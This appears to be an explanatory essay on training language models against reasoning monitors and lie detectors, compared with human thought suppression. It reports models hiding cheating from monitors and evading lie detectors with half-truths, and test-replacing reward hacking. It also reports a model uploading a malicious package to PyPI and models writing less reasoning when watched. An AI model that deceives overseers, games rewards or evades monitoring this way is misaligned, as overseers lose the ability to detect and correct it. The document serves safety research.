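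Yan and Hewitt's result shows that size alone doesn't keep a model's reasoning informative when training scores only the output. The conflict with the instructions wasn't essential, because the monitor did no better on average when they removed the word limit from the prompt. They didn't penalise anything, so the result isn't an example of a penalty spilling over. It also doesn't show that the models once disclosed more.

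Yan and Hewitt also made the models' reasoning more open. They had another language model examine the training attempts and their rewards, then describe what the reward seemed to favour. They trained the original models again with this description in half of the prompts, so that the models would learn to state the aim in their reasoning. The monitor's detection rate rose from 18% to 85%, with some increase in false alarms. The models still cheated in 79% of attempts, so most of the change was in what they disclosed.

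*Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (OpenAI, 2025) provides the main evidence on the other side. OpenAI tracked two of its largest reinforcement learning runs with tests covering 24 environments. The reasoning became more informative early in training and didn't become materially less so later. This is evidence against any large, general loss of openness in ordinary training at that scale. But OpenAI tracked only two runs and didn't compare otherwise identical models trained with and without an output penalty, which a test of spillover requires. The company also lists indirect pressure on the reasoning as a possible risk.

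A general score can also miss a narrow change, as Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. OpenAI had discovered that some of the graders used to train its recent models had access to the chain of thought. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, which Redwood considers moderately strong evidence that the accident did little harm.

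The review then describes a case that the evidence wouldn't rule out. Suppose the model's reasoning mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, or 15 in every million of all attempts, and the grader marked down only those. Over a very large training run, the model might still learn to leave such goals out of its reasoning, while a score based on other kinds of reasoning stayed the same. The reviewer puts the chance of this kind of harm at perhaps 3%, but finds it plausible that spillover from ordinary output training matters more than the accident did.

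In a similar accident, Anthropic exposed the reasoning to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. In Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models write out much less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, and that these accidents aren't the main cause. He suspects that the models don't distinguish strongly between thinking and answering, and sometimes do their thinking in the output, where it is graded during training. If he's right, the shared-weights route would be operating in a commercial model. Greenblatt offers no measurements, but Anthropic could test the idea by training two copies of a model, only one with an output penalty, and comparing how much of the same misbehaviour each discloses in its reasoning.

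## When does training against a detector produce honesty, and when evasion?

Developers can look at a model's internal activity instead of relying on what it writes about itself. As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, and these tend to differ between honest and deceptive answers. A detector is a small classifier that picks up the difference. Using one in training carries much the same risk as penalising a model's reasoning or output, because the model could learn to tell lies that the detector misses.

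In Cundy and Gleave's *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), models trained against a lie detector learned to lie without being detected in some runs and became mostly honest in others. The outcome depended on the share of lies the detector caught, how much the model could experiment during training, and how strongly training kept it close to an honest starting point.

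### A detector that only labels data

Cundy and Gleave, of the research organisation FAR.AI, imagined a developer with expensive expert raters who recognise lies and cheaper raters who miss them and prefer a pleasing lie to the truth. The experts label a small part of the data to train a detector, which then checks the rest. Answers it flags go to the experts, and the others go to the cheaper raters. In the experiment, a formula stood in for both kinds of rater.

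The data came from DolusChat, a set of about 65,000 examples that Cundy and Gleave built. Each example contains background facts for an assistant, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one, a glitch has caused an app to recommend unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the glitch, while the deceptive one denies any unusual incident and mentions that usage is up 12%. An answer counted as deceptive only if the background facts directly contradicted it, so the researchers could count lies without relying on the detector. GPT-4o did the counting and agreed with human judgments 91% of the time.

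Cundy and Gleave trained the detector on 5% of the examples. It read the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, at the end of each answer. Given a random lie and a random truthful answer, it scored the lie higher 99.3% of the time. Lowering the score needed to flag an answer would catch more lies but also cause more false alarms. Catching over 99% of lies meant flagging more than 10% of truthful answers.

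The detector only decided which kind of rater judged an answer. It read the internal activity of the original model, not the model in training, so the trained model could escape it only by choosing different words, not by changing its own internal activity.

### What a lie is worth

An undetected lie earned 2, the truth earned 1, and a detected lie earned −1. If the detector catches a share p of lies, a lie earns on average

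2 × (1 − p) − 1 × p = 2 − 3p.

The average reward for a lie falls below the reward for the truth once the detector catches more than a third of lies. A detector that caught half of them should therefore have been enough to favor honesty, since the average reward for a lie would have been 0.5. But in one kind of training, models lied in over 85% of their answers when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, the rate at which the average reward for a lie was −0.1.

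However, p is an average over the lies in the dataset, and a model can write its own lies. Suppose three-quarters of the dataset's lies are flat denials, of which the detector catches 90%, and a quarter are vague half-truths, of which it catches 10%. Overall, it catches 70%. A flat denial then earns −0.7 and a half-truth earns 1.7. Telling the truth would earn more than mixing lies in the dataset's proportions, but telling only half-truths would earn more than either. Honesty earns the most only if the detector catches more than a third of every kind of lie that the model can find.

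That example is invented, but three answers that Cundy and Gleave sampled from one of the deceptive models fit it. Two were evasive or admitted part of the truth, and the detector gave both very low scores. The third was a more direct lie and scored higher.

### Learning from attempts and learning from pairs

Whether a model finds the half-truths depends partly on the training method. Cundy and Gleave compared two.

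In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes eight answers to each question, and a reward model, a separate network trained to predict the raters' preferences, scores them. Training then favours the answers that score above the group's average, as in the earlier example of ten attempts. Suppose six of the eight answers are truthful, one is a flat denial and one is a half-truth. With the rewards above, the average is 0.875. The half-truth beats it by 0.825 and each truthful answer by only 0.125, so training reinforces the half-truth much more strongly than any single truthful answer. The next batch is more likely to contain half-truths, and some of those may be even better at avoiding detection.

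Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on fixed pairs of answers, making the one raters preferred more probable relative to the one they rejected. The model generates no answers during training and is shown only one lie per question, so it gets no feedback on whether a different wording would have escaped detection.

Three of the resulting models show the contrast, each tested on the same 100 questions:

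| Method | Share of lies caught during labelling | Share of the model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Across runs, models trained with GRPO switched abruptly from mostly honest to mostly deceptive as the detector caught fewer lies. With DPO, the lying rate rose gradually and stayed under 25% at realistic detection rates.

The original model already lied in 22% of its answers, though many of those cases were unusual. In some, for example, the background facts said that outsiders were forcing the assistant to lie. Compared with this baseline, the best GRPO model improved most. A DPO model that lies 15% of the time is somewhat more honest than the original, but one that lies nearly 25% of the time has not improved.

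DPO may also have a better record because its ability to learn is limited. Under the raters' formula, an undetected lie beat the truth about 73% of the time, and a detected lie did so about 12% of the time. So when the detector catches 82% of lies, the lie wins in about 23% of pairs. Cundy and Gleave suggest that DPO learns this overall preference without learning which lies escape the detector. That helps avoid evasion, but methods that learn from a model's own attempts perform better than DPO in general comparisons, so developers have a reason to use them anyway.

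### The price of moving away from an honest model

GRPO also includes a KL penalty, a cost for drifting from a reference model. The reference here was a version of the model that had only learned to imitate the answers the raters preferred. Training maximises

reward − β × KL,

where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the price of moving. Developers usually include this penalty to limit reward hacking, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a central concern when a model trains on a learned reward.

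The penalty can also keep a model honest, and the mathematics shows why β matters so much. If one answer earns g more than another, the best balance between reward and drift multiplies the odds of choosing the first over the second by

e^(g/β).

In the invented example, a half-truth earns 0.7 more than the truth. Suppose the reference model tells one half-truth for every 1,000 truthful answers. After enough training, the result would be:

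| β | Odds of a half-truth multiplied by | Half-truths as a share of these answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 33 | 3% |
| 0.1 | about 1,100 | 52% |
| 0.05 | about 1.2 million | 99.9% |

Halving the penalty coefficient β squares the multiplier, so a modest change in β can turn a rare lie into the usual answer. The experiment may not match these percentages, because its rewards came from an imperfect reward model and training stops before reaching the optimum.

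It did show the same steep pattern. With a detector that caught around 70% of lies, deception fell towards zero as Cundy and Gleave raised β. When they set β below 0.05, about 90% of answers were lies that the detector missed. At the lowest setting, the answers all followed one stilted template, which suggests the model had found a formula that evaded the detector. When the detector caught around 90% of lies, β made much less difference. With DPO, β made no clear difference.

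A strong penalty also limits useful changes to the model. Cundy and Gleave doubt that it would be practical for the most advanced models, since developers use ever lower values of β when training models to reason. If the reference model is dishonest, keeping the trained model close to it would also preserve the dishonesty.

### A better reward model can make things worse

A model trained with GRPO can exploit the detector's blind spots only if the reward model has learned them from examples of undetected lies. Cundy and Gleave trained the reward model on 58,500 pairs. A detector that catches 57% of lies leaves about 25,000 undetected, and one that catches 95% leaves about 2,900. A more sensitive detector therefore lowers the average reward for lying and also makes it harder to learn which lies are still rewarded.

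To test the effect of a more capable reward model, Cundy and Gleave trained one on the exact rewards instead of the raters' noisy choices. Training then required a detection rate about 15 percentage points higher to produce honesty. Accuracy is normally desirable in a reward model, but this one also reproduced the detector's mistakes more accurately.

This doesn't fully explain how abrupt the switch was. As the detection rate fell from 88% to 70%, the share of undetected lies that the stronger reward model recognised rose from about 35% to about 55%, while deception jumped from around 25% to 90%. Cundy and Gleave thought the change in recognition was too small to explain the jump in deception by itself. The exponential rule could explain the rest, because with β at 0.1, as in these runs, raising the extra reward for lying by 0.3 multiplies the odds of a lie by about 20.

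The evasion was fairly shallow. Nearly all the answers from the GRPO model that lied 93% of the time scored just low enough to avoid a flag, but many still scored much higher than truthful answers. The same detector could have caught them with a lower threshold, at the expense of more false alarms. Training had rewarded the model for scoring below the original threshold, but not for scoring any lower than that.

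### Larger models and unfamiliar data

Cundy and Gleave also trained Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights. They found no clear trend with size because results varied so much between runs. All three sizes were mostly honest when the detector caught over 90% of lies. They thought larger models might be more honest, because detectors work better on them, or more evasive, because larger reward models should need fewer examples to learn which lies the detector misses.

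*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a team that includes both earlier authors, gives a more definite answer. The team trained five Llama models with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights. They adjusted the KL penalty so that every model drifted about equally far from its reference during training, which makes the sizes easier to compare. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected lies made up 34% of answers in the smallest model and 14% in the largest. Larger Qwen models also did better when the detection rate was high.

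The larger reward models did learn a stronger preference for undetected lies, as Cundy and Gleave had feared. But the larger reference models were more honest to begin with, which outweighed this effect. The trend is encouraging, although 14% is still about one answer in seven, and the team ran few experiments at the largest size. The results also don't show what would happen with a weaker KL penalty, since the amount of drift was the same throughout and fairly small.

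The follow-up also addressed one of the limits that Cundy and Gleave had acknowledged. In their experiment, the detector was trained on the same kind of data it later checked. A real developer may have to train a detector on one kind of lie and use it on another. When Hollinsworth and colleagues did this, the Llama models became about as honest as before, but the detectors raised more false alarms. For Qwen models, a detector set to catch 90% of lies flagged more than 30% of truthful answers. At that rate, the experts would spend much of their time checking truthful answers.

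A developer could save the experts' time by rejecting every flagged answer automatically. Each false alarm would then penalize a truthful answer, so a model might learn to avoid whatever makes truthful answers look suspicious. In early tests of this approach, Cundy and Gleave saw lying rise again when they pushed the detection rate above 90%, which also increased the false alarms. In the follow-up, however, automatic rejection did about as well as expert review, even with a detector that flagged up to half of the truthful answers.

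### When honesty doesn't always pay

In all these experiments, a truthful answer was always available and earned the same reward. Cundy and Gleave note that their dataset doesn't measure how good an answer is or whether it solves the user's problem. On a difficult task, by contrast, a model may work honestly, fail and earn very little, which strengthens the incentive to cheat.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems where it could cheat by replacing the tests. They could check for cheating directly by running the real tests. The model earned 3 points for passing and 0.5 for code that ran, and lost 3 if the monitor flagged it. If a monitor is right 90% of the time, a cheat earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points on average. The researchers estimated that an honest attempt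 earned about 1.25, because the model solved around 35% of the problems and sometimes lost points to false alarms. On the same figures, cheating would earn more if the model could solve fewer than about 20% of the problems.

Without a monitor, the model learned to cheat in all ten training runs on the hardest set of problems but in only 60% of runs on the easiest set. Easier problems also reduced cheating when a monitor was present.

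The same study is a good test of whether models exploit particular blind spots. Wong and colleagues created artificial monitors by randomly reversing some of the correct labels. These monitors have no blind spots because they are equally likely to miss any given cheat. They suppressed cheating at least as well as real detectors and language-model judges that had been equally or more accurate before training. The detection rate alone therefore predicts the outcome well only when errors are random, but a real detector's errors usually follow a pattern that a model can learn.

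The detection rate also depends on when it is measured. Several judges were about equally accurate before training but held up very differently once a model was training against them. One judge's accuracy fell by 43%. Three others that were not used in the training lost 30 to 34% of their accuracy on the same model's answers, so a developer who kept one of them as an independent check would have been misled too.

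Detectors that read the model's internal activity had a further problem here, because they read the model being trained rather than an unchanged copy. The model first learned to cheat in ways the detector already tended to miss. Later, its internal activity shifted so that the same kind of answer received a lower score from the detector. The study used only one small model, and the result may depend on how good its detectors were, but Cundy and Gleave's design didn't allow the model to evade detection by shifting its internal activity.

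### Does honesty improve on a separate test?

One response to a model that shifts its internal activity is to keep updating the detector. A team from ETH Zurich and Tübingen did this in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026). They trained Qwen3-14B directly on the detector's score, with a KL penalty, and retrained the detector on the model's current internal activity after each step. In related tests on harmful requests, a fixed detector soon stopped being useful because its score improved as intended while much of the harmful behaviour remained.

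The team measured honesty with MASK, a benchmark that compares what a model says under pressure with what it otherwise says it believes. The detector had no part in the scoring, and the training questions came from a different dataset. The honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of detector, with little loss of general ability. The answers stayed relevant and coherent, so the model wasn't avoiding lies by changing the subject or writing nonsense.

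This is the clearest evidence that training against a detector can make a model more honest and not just harder to catch. The size of the gain is less certain because the test had only 100 questions, which leaves a margin of error of several percentage points either way. The team also used those questions to choose the best stage of each training run, which tends to make the result better than it would be on new questions.

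After training, a new detector could still separate the model's honest and dishonest answers almost as well as one trained on the original model. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) similarly found that retraining a toxicity detector after DPO restored most of its accuracy. In both cases, the model still contained the information that detectors rely on, although an old detector might no longer detect it.

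The detector can also read a frozen copy of the model, which training can't alter. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used this approach to reduce hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. They rewarded Gemma-3-12B for correcting or withdrawing claims that a detector had flagged. The full system hallucinated 58% less than the original model, but most of that reduction came from running the detectors and inserting corrections while the model was writing. The trained model on its own hallucinated 10% less. It made about as many factual claims as before, so it hadn't improved just by saying less.

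Prasad and colleagues saw no sign that the model had learned to evade the detector. However, the same AI system graded the final answers and labelled the detector's training examples. If that system tended to miss certain false claims, the detector could have learned to miss them too, and a model that made more of them would have looked more accurate on both measures.

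## Do people and models fail for the same reason?

In both white bear experiments and penalised training, the visible signs of a problem can become rarer while the problem continues. But the best-known explanation of the white bear effect, Wegner's ironic process theory, doesn't easily apply to models. It assumes that the mind keeps searching for the forbidden thought, whereas obfuscation requires only a reward that depends on what a monitor can detect. People who hide a feeling or keep a secret are a closer match for the models, because they are also responding to what someone else can see.

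### Reports and what they report on

The first reason to compare the two effects is that researchers measure both indirectly, by counting bell rings for people and a monitor's flags for models. The earlier equation for the monitor, F = C × r, also fits the bell if F is the number of rings, C the number of thoughts and r the share of thoughts that the person reports.

There is some evidence that r changes in people. In the study by Wegner and colleagues, unpractised suppressors reported fewer thoughts of bears, and the immediate enhancement that Wang and colleagues found under cognitive load came mostly from measures other than self-report. Similarly, Slepian and colleagues say that people suppressing a topic report it less often than people concentrating on it, yet the suppressed topic seems to come to mind more readily in colour-naming tasks. This looks a lot like a model that writes less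 about cheating but cheats just as often.

The evidence about people is weaker, though. Researchers can count a model's cheats independently, but even colour naming doesn't count a person's thoughts, so C remains unknown. Suppression also doesn't always reduce the thoughts people report. Even in Slepian and colleagues' study, suppressors reported more thoughts of evaluation than students who had heard the topic mentioned and could think about anything. Nor does under-reporting easily explain the rebound, which appears after everyone is allowed to think about the bear.

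A bell ring also differs from a chain of thought because it only reports a thought that has already occurred, while a model's written reasoning on a hard problem is part of the thinking. A penalty that removes the text might therefore prevent a complicated cheat, but a student who stops ringing the bell can think about bears as easily as before.

### Where the comparison breaks down

| | White bear experiment | Penalised training |
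|---|---|---|
| Who suppresses | The person, who knows what to avoid | A training process that changes the model's weights |
| What researchers count | Reported thoughts, or how easily a word comes to mind | The monitor's flags and, in the better experiments, actual cheats |
| Timescale | Minutes | Often thousands of attempts |
| Role of load | Makes failure during suppression more likely, according to Wegner | Obfuscation occurs without it |
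| When the pressure ends | The person stops trying and may think of the bear more | The weights stay as they are unless someone trains the model again |

The most important difference is that students in white bear experiments suppress their own thoughts, while in penalised training the developer does the suppressing. A student hears the prohibition and has to remember it to obey it, and most of the psychological explanations depend on this. Wegner's monitoring process searches for the bear because the student intends to avoid it. Reactance requires the student to notice a restriction, and motivational inference requires the student to find the restriction hard to obey. In penalised training, the developer may never tell the model that anything is forbidden.

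Even a program much simpler than a language model can obfuscate. Suppose a program only chooses at random between working honestly, cheating openly and cheating silently, and contains nothing but the probability of each. Honest work earns 0.3 points on average and a silent cheat earns 1. An open cheat also earns 1, but a penalty cancels this. Each round of training multiplies each probability by e^reward (1.35 for honest work, 2.72 for silent cheating and 1 for open cheating), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%.

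| | Honest work | Open cheating | Silent cheating | All cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 54% | 6% | 60% |
| After three rounds with the penalty | 36% | 20% | 44% | 64% |
| After three more rounds without it | 6% | 29% | 65% | 94% |
| After six rounds, never penalised | 1% | 89% | 10% | 99% |

Under the penalty, the program cheats slightly more, but the share of cheating that is open falls from 90% to 31%. The program has no thoughts to suppress, so obfuscation can occur without thought suppression.

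A language model could still have something like Wegner's monitoring process. For example, it might learn to check its own words for anything the monitor would flag. But obfuscation alone isn't evidence of such a check, because the three-option program obfuscates without one.

The timescales differ too. Wang and colleagues note that researchers have generally tracked the rebound only for as long as the suppression lasted, so it is unclear whether it continues beyond about ten minutes. A change to a model's weights doesn't wear off with time. Wegner speculated that with long practice, the effortful part of suppression could become more automatic and less vulnerable to mental load. If so, a trained model would be more like someone who has avoided a thought for years than a student who has tried for five minutes.

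In his 2009 review, Wegner writes that the rebound appears mainly when people stop trying to suppress a thought or when someone encourages them to return to it. A model no longer faces the penalty after training, but it may not be trying to suppress anything in the first place. It keeps producing whatever training made likely.

### White bears in prompts

Some AI researchers have already published this comparison, but for instructions in a prompt rather than penalties in training. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of nine openly available models and cites two papers with a pink elephant in the title, by Hwang and colleagues (2024) and Vrabcová and colleagues (2025). Because a prompt names the thing to avoid, it matches the original experiment better than a training penalty does.

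Mann and colleagues gave the models a topic and told them not to mention a particular word, such as "Eiffel" in a text about Paris. They then added other text as a load, up to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), and measured how probable the forbidden word had become. They report that the instruction made the word more likely, though GPT-OSS-20B showed little of this effect or the reverse. They call this ironic rebound, but it is closer to immediate enhancement because the instruction was still in force.

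They also switched off individual attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Some heads made the forbidden word more likely and others less likely. A head that simply copies recent words would also make a forbidden word more likely, so this result doesn't by itself show that models have Wegner's two processes.

The experiment has the same problem. Language models tend to repeat words they have recently read. The comparison prompts omitted the whole instruction, including the forbidden word, and the main measure used as its baseline the word's probability after the longest stretches of added text, when the instruction was far back. Either comparison could show an increase because the model had just read "Eiffel", even if the words "do not mention" had no effect.

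The added text is also an odd kind of load because it puts distance between the instruction and the answer, whereas remembering a nine-digit number gives a person a second task to do at the same time. Wegner's theory predicts that heavy load makes the effect stronger. Mann and colleagues describe the effect as growing as the added text gets longer, but their main measure defines it as zero, on average, at the greatest lengths.

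Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, looked at internal activity instead. In their example, a model describes a kitchen without mentioning knives but may still drift towards chopping and cutting boards. They trained simple classifiers to recognise concepts from the activity of Llama-3.1-8B, then told the model to avoid those concepts and excluded any answers in which it failed.

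The classifiers detected a concept more strongly when the prompt forbade it than when the prompt didn't mention it. This was also true when the prompt described the concept without naming it, so the model wasn't merely echoing a word, though the description still conveyed the concept. At the last token, the signal from a directly forbidden concept peaked in the early layers and then faded, while the signal from a concept that was mentioned but not forbidden stayed strong.

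Ramnauth and Scassellati expected models to pay more attention to a forbidden concept than to one that was simply mentioned. On average they paid slightly less, although some attention heads paid more. So there is good evidence that a model still represents a concept it is told to avoid, but much less evidence that the prohibition strengthens that representation. Both studies would benefit from a comparison prompt that mentions the concept in passing without forbidding or requesting it, much like the instructions Slepian and colleagues gave their comparison group.

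### Hiding a feeling

A penalty on a model's reasoning acts on what is visible, so a closer human parallel may be expressive suppression, or hiding the outward signs of an emotion. In 1993, Gross and Levenson showed 85 people a disgusting film and told some of them to behave so that an observer wouldn't know they were feeling anything. Those people showed less emotion, but hiding it had no effect on how much they reported feeling.

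Gross (1998), in *Antecedent- and Response-Focused Emotion Regulation*, compared hiding an emotion with changing it at an earlier stage. He showed 120 students a film of an arm amputation. A third simply watched, a third were asked to hide their feelings, and a third were asked to think about the film objectively, in terms of its technical details, so that they would feel nothing. Coders rated the students' expressions without knowing which instruction each had received.

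| Instruction | Rise in visible disgust | Reported disgust, compared with watching | Rise in skin conductance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just watch | 2.30 | | 0.34 |
| Hide any feelings | 0.35 | No reliable difference | 0.79 |
| Think about the technical details | 0.82 | Lower | 0.13 |

People who hid their feelings showed the least disgust, but they reported feeling about as much as people who just watched. Their skin conductance, a sign of physical arousal, rose more. Thinking about technical details reduced both the expression and the feeling of disgust, though it didn't reliably lower arousal compared with just watching. An observer who saw only faces would have judged hiding more successful.

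As in obfuscation, the instruction to hide changed the outward sign but not its cause. The film was just as disgusting, and a model penalised for revealing cheating in its reasoning still earns the task reward if it cheats without saying so. Gross also describes a social problem with hiding emotions that applies to monitoring. If we accidentally anger someone and they hide it, we may not apologise or do anything differently, and they may stay angry.

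Gross's experiment found that hiding a feeling leaves it unchanged, but with 40 people in each group, it could have missed a moderate difference. Hiding also seems to change some feelings. *Hiding feelings* (Gross and Levenson, 1997) compared 90 women who hid their reactions to films with 90 who simply watched. Those who hid their reactions reported less amusement during both sad and amusing films. Penalising a model's visible reasoning can likewise change its behaviour as well as the text.

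The students also had no incentive to fail. Unlike a model, which gains reward by cheating, they gained nothing by feeling disgusted, and they had no reason to deceive the experimenter, who asked them directly how they felt.

### Keeping a secret

People with a secret do have a reason to deceive. *Covering Up What Can't Be Seen* (Smart and Wegner, 1999) studied women at the University of Virginia, some of whom had reported signs of an eating disorder and were reluctant to disclose them. Each woman played someone with or without an eating disorder while answering increasingly personal questions about food and body image. The interviewer, who was working with the experimenters, didn't know whether the woman really showed signs of one. A woman who had these signs and played someone without a disorder was keeping her own secret.

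In the first study, with 61 women, those keeping the secret said they often pushed thoughts about their eating or body out of mind, averaging 5.71 on a seven-point scale. Women with the same signs who played someone with a disorder averaged 3.53. Nobody had told the women keeping the secret to suppress these thoughts, so pressure to hide something from another person can apparently lead people to try to stop thinking about it.

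Judges who listened to the recordings noticed no such struggle. They rated the women keeping the secret as less uncomfortable than women who played the same role with nothing to hide (2.32 versus 3.42). In a second study, with 74 women on video, the judges thought women playing someone with an eating disorder were concealing more than women playing someone without one. Their ratings depended on the role and did not single out the women who were keeping a secret. A monitor that judges a model by how its reasoning looks has a similar problem.

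The evidence that the secret came back to mind is weaker. In the first study, the women keeping it scored higher for intrusive thoughts (0.63 versus 0.54 for women with the same signs who played someone with a disorder). But the score was a ratio that deliberate thoughts lowered. Women playing someone with a disorder had to think about it on purpose, which could account for some of the gap. In the second study, the scores were 0.60 and 0.58, and the difference was not reliable.

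Smart and Wegner also used less direct measures in the second study. During the interview, women filled in the first letters of incomplete words. Words related to eating disorders came to mind more and more readily for everyone, but most steeply for the women keeping the secret. Afterwards, while remembering a seven-digit number, these women took longer to name the colours of words such as "thighs" than of neutral words (831 versus 759 milliseconds). Words about dieting had no clear effect, and the groups did not differ reliably overall. Smart and Wegner call the colour-naming results "suggestive but not conclusive."

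Secrecy is a closer match for penalised training than the white bear task in two respects, because someone else is watching and there is something to gain by hiding. But Smart and Wegner attribute preoccupation with the secret to thought suppression, so their account still requires an inner search. A model could hide its cheating without any preoccupation. The women's apparent ease in concealing their eating habits may be a better parallel. Smart and Wegner suggest that long practice had made this second nature, and training also gives a model a great deal of practice.

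### What happens when the penalty is lifted?

One way to separate the explanations is to look for a rebound once the penalty ends. The three-option program shows why the rate of cheating after that point must be compared with an unpenalised twin's rate, not with the old rate.

In the program, cheating starts at 60%, is at 64% when the penalty ends, and reaches 94% three rounds later. It rises because open cheating now earns as many points as silent cheating, and both earn more than honest work. The rise resembles a rebound, but an identical program that never had the penalty reaches 99% over the same six rounds. The penalty in this example only takes points away from cheating, so it can't leave the program cheating more than it would have without the penalty.

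The simple reward explanation wouldn't predict that a language model would cheat more than its unpenalised twin. If one did, something like a rebound might be responsible, but experimenters would first have to rule out false alarms from the monitor. If a monitor flags honest attempts more often than silent cheats, as happened with one obfuscating model in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, the penalty favours silent cheating over honesty. After enough training, that could also make the model cheat more than its twin.

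Experimenters could also tell the model, without changing its weights, that nobody is reading its reasoning any more. If it then cheated more, or wrote about its cheating more openly, it would be responding to whether someone was watching, which is more like keeping a secret than like failing to stop thinking about a white bear.

### Does a replacement goal help?

If searching for the forbidden thing causes the failure, people and models should do better when they have something else to aim for, as some students did with the red Volkswagen. Wang and colleagues describe this technique as turning avoidance of one thought into approach towards another.

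*Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) applies Wegner's theory to models that write reasoning for an answer they already have. Telling a model not to reveal the answer tied its reasoning more closely to that answer, while giving it a structure to follow worked better. The paper argues that the instruction backfires because a model has to keep the answer active to check that it isn't revealing it. But a structural plan also changes what the model works from, which could reduce the answer's influence even if there is no such check.

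In training, the reward explanation predicts that a replacement goal will help only if it changes which behaviour earns the most reward. Suppose the developer drops the penalty and gives a bonus b to reasoning that describes an honest method. An honest attempt then earns 0.3 + b on average, while a cheat with a false description of honest work earns 1 + b, which is 0.7 more whatever the size of b. If the bonus instead goes only to solutions that pass hidden tests, and cheats always fail those tests, an honest attempt earns 0.3 × (1 + b) on average and a cheat earns 1. Honest work then earns more if b is above about 2.3.

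A direct test would keep the reward the same and change only the instructions. Experimenters could train two copies of a model with the same penalty for mentioning an answer file, telling one copy not to mention the file and asking the other to explain each step of its solution without naming the file. If an inner search causes the hiding, the second copy should hide its use of the file less often. If the reward causes it, both copies should hide it about equally often, because using the file without mentioning it gets the same reward under either instruction.

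## Should developers train against what a monitor reads?

When a monitor catches a model planning to cheat, the developer can use that finding in training or keep it out. Some researchers hold that reasoning should never affect the reward, because a monitor stops being good evidence about a model once it becomes a training target. Others would accept such training if the monitor catches most cheating, training keeps the model close to an honest starting point, and a separate measure checks what the model does. Developers can also leave the monitor out of the reward and address the cause of the cheating by repairing the flawed task or teaching the model how to reason about it.

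### Keeping reasoning out of the reward

An invented example shows the harm a penalty on reasoning can do. Suppose a developer trains 100 models without this penalty. Of these, 75 cheat and write about it, 5 cheat without writing about it, and 20 don't cheat. A monitor that flags every model that writes about cheating clears the other 25. Since 20 of those don't cheat, a cleared model has an 80% chance of being honest.

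Now suppose the developer penalises the reasoning, which makes 15 of the 75 open cheats honest and the other 60 silent. The monitor clears all 100 models, but only 35 are honest. The penalty has improved the models on average, but a model that the monitor clears now has a 35% chance of being honest, down from 80%. The developer also can't tell which models still need work.

A developer who never penalises reasoning can still act on what the monitor finds, for instance by investigating the task or discarding the model. Discarding models also favours silent cheats, but the example had only five. Training can add to that number by turning open cheats into silent ones, whereas discarding only removes existing models. This difference would shrink if a developer discarded models hundreds of times and built each new one from the survivors.

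Tomek Korbak, who co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* and now works at OpenAI, gives another reason for caution. In a comment quoted by the newsletter Transformer, he calls the ability to monitor reasoning a core part of OpenAI's safety strategy and says it has "no good substitute now".

The main drawback of not training on reasoning is that bad reasoning may survive into a released model. In one case from Anthropic's assessment of several cybersecurity incidents, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. The model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, although it had clear evidence that it was on the real internet. A developer who won't train on reasoning can't directly penalise that mistaken belief. It has to penalise the upload or find tasks in which ignoring such evidence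 leads to failure. Until one of these works, outsiders bear the risk.

Penalising the sentence "this is a simulation" might not have worked either, since the model could have stopped writing it and uploaded the package anyway. And Anthropic learned from the written reasoning how the model had misread its situation.

Reasoning can also become less informative even if nobody means to penalise it. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that OpenAI tested on more than 13,000 tasks whether its models could change their visible reasoning when told to. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking did so in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. Astra also sometimes wrote much less when told that a monitor was reading. In some successful simulated attacks, it wrote no reasoning and only issued commands.

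OpenAI points out in its safety overview for Astra that these results come mostly from tests where the model was told to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. Still, the decline has continued with GPT-6.2 Astra, which evades monitors better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's account of its system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Keeping reasoning out of the reward removes one cause of the decline, but others may remain, including spillover from training on outputs.

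### What the companies disclose

OpenAI has a policy against grading the chain of thought during reinforcement learning, but a new automated system found that it had accidentally done so, as described earlier, in some training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and two smaller models. GPT-5.5 was unaffected. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI says its analysis can't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It expects that enough pressure on the reasoning would make monitoring worse, so it has kept the policy and is working to prevent further accidents.

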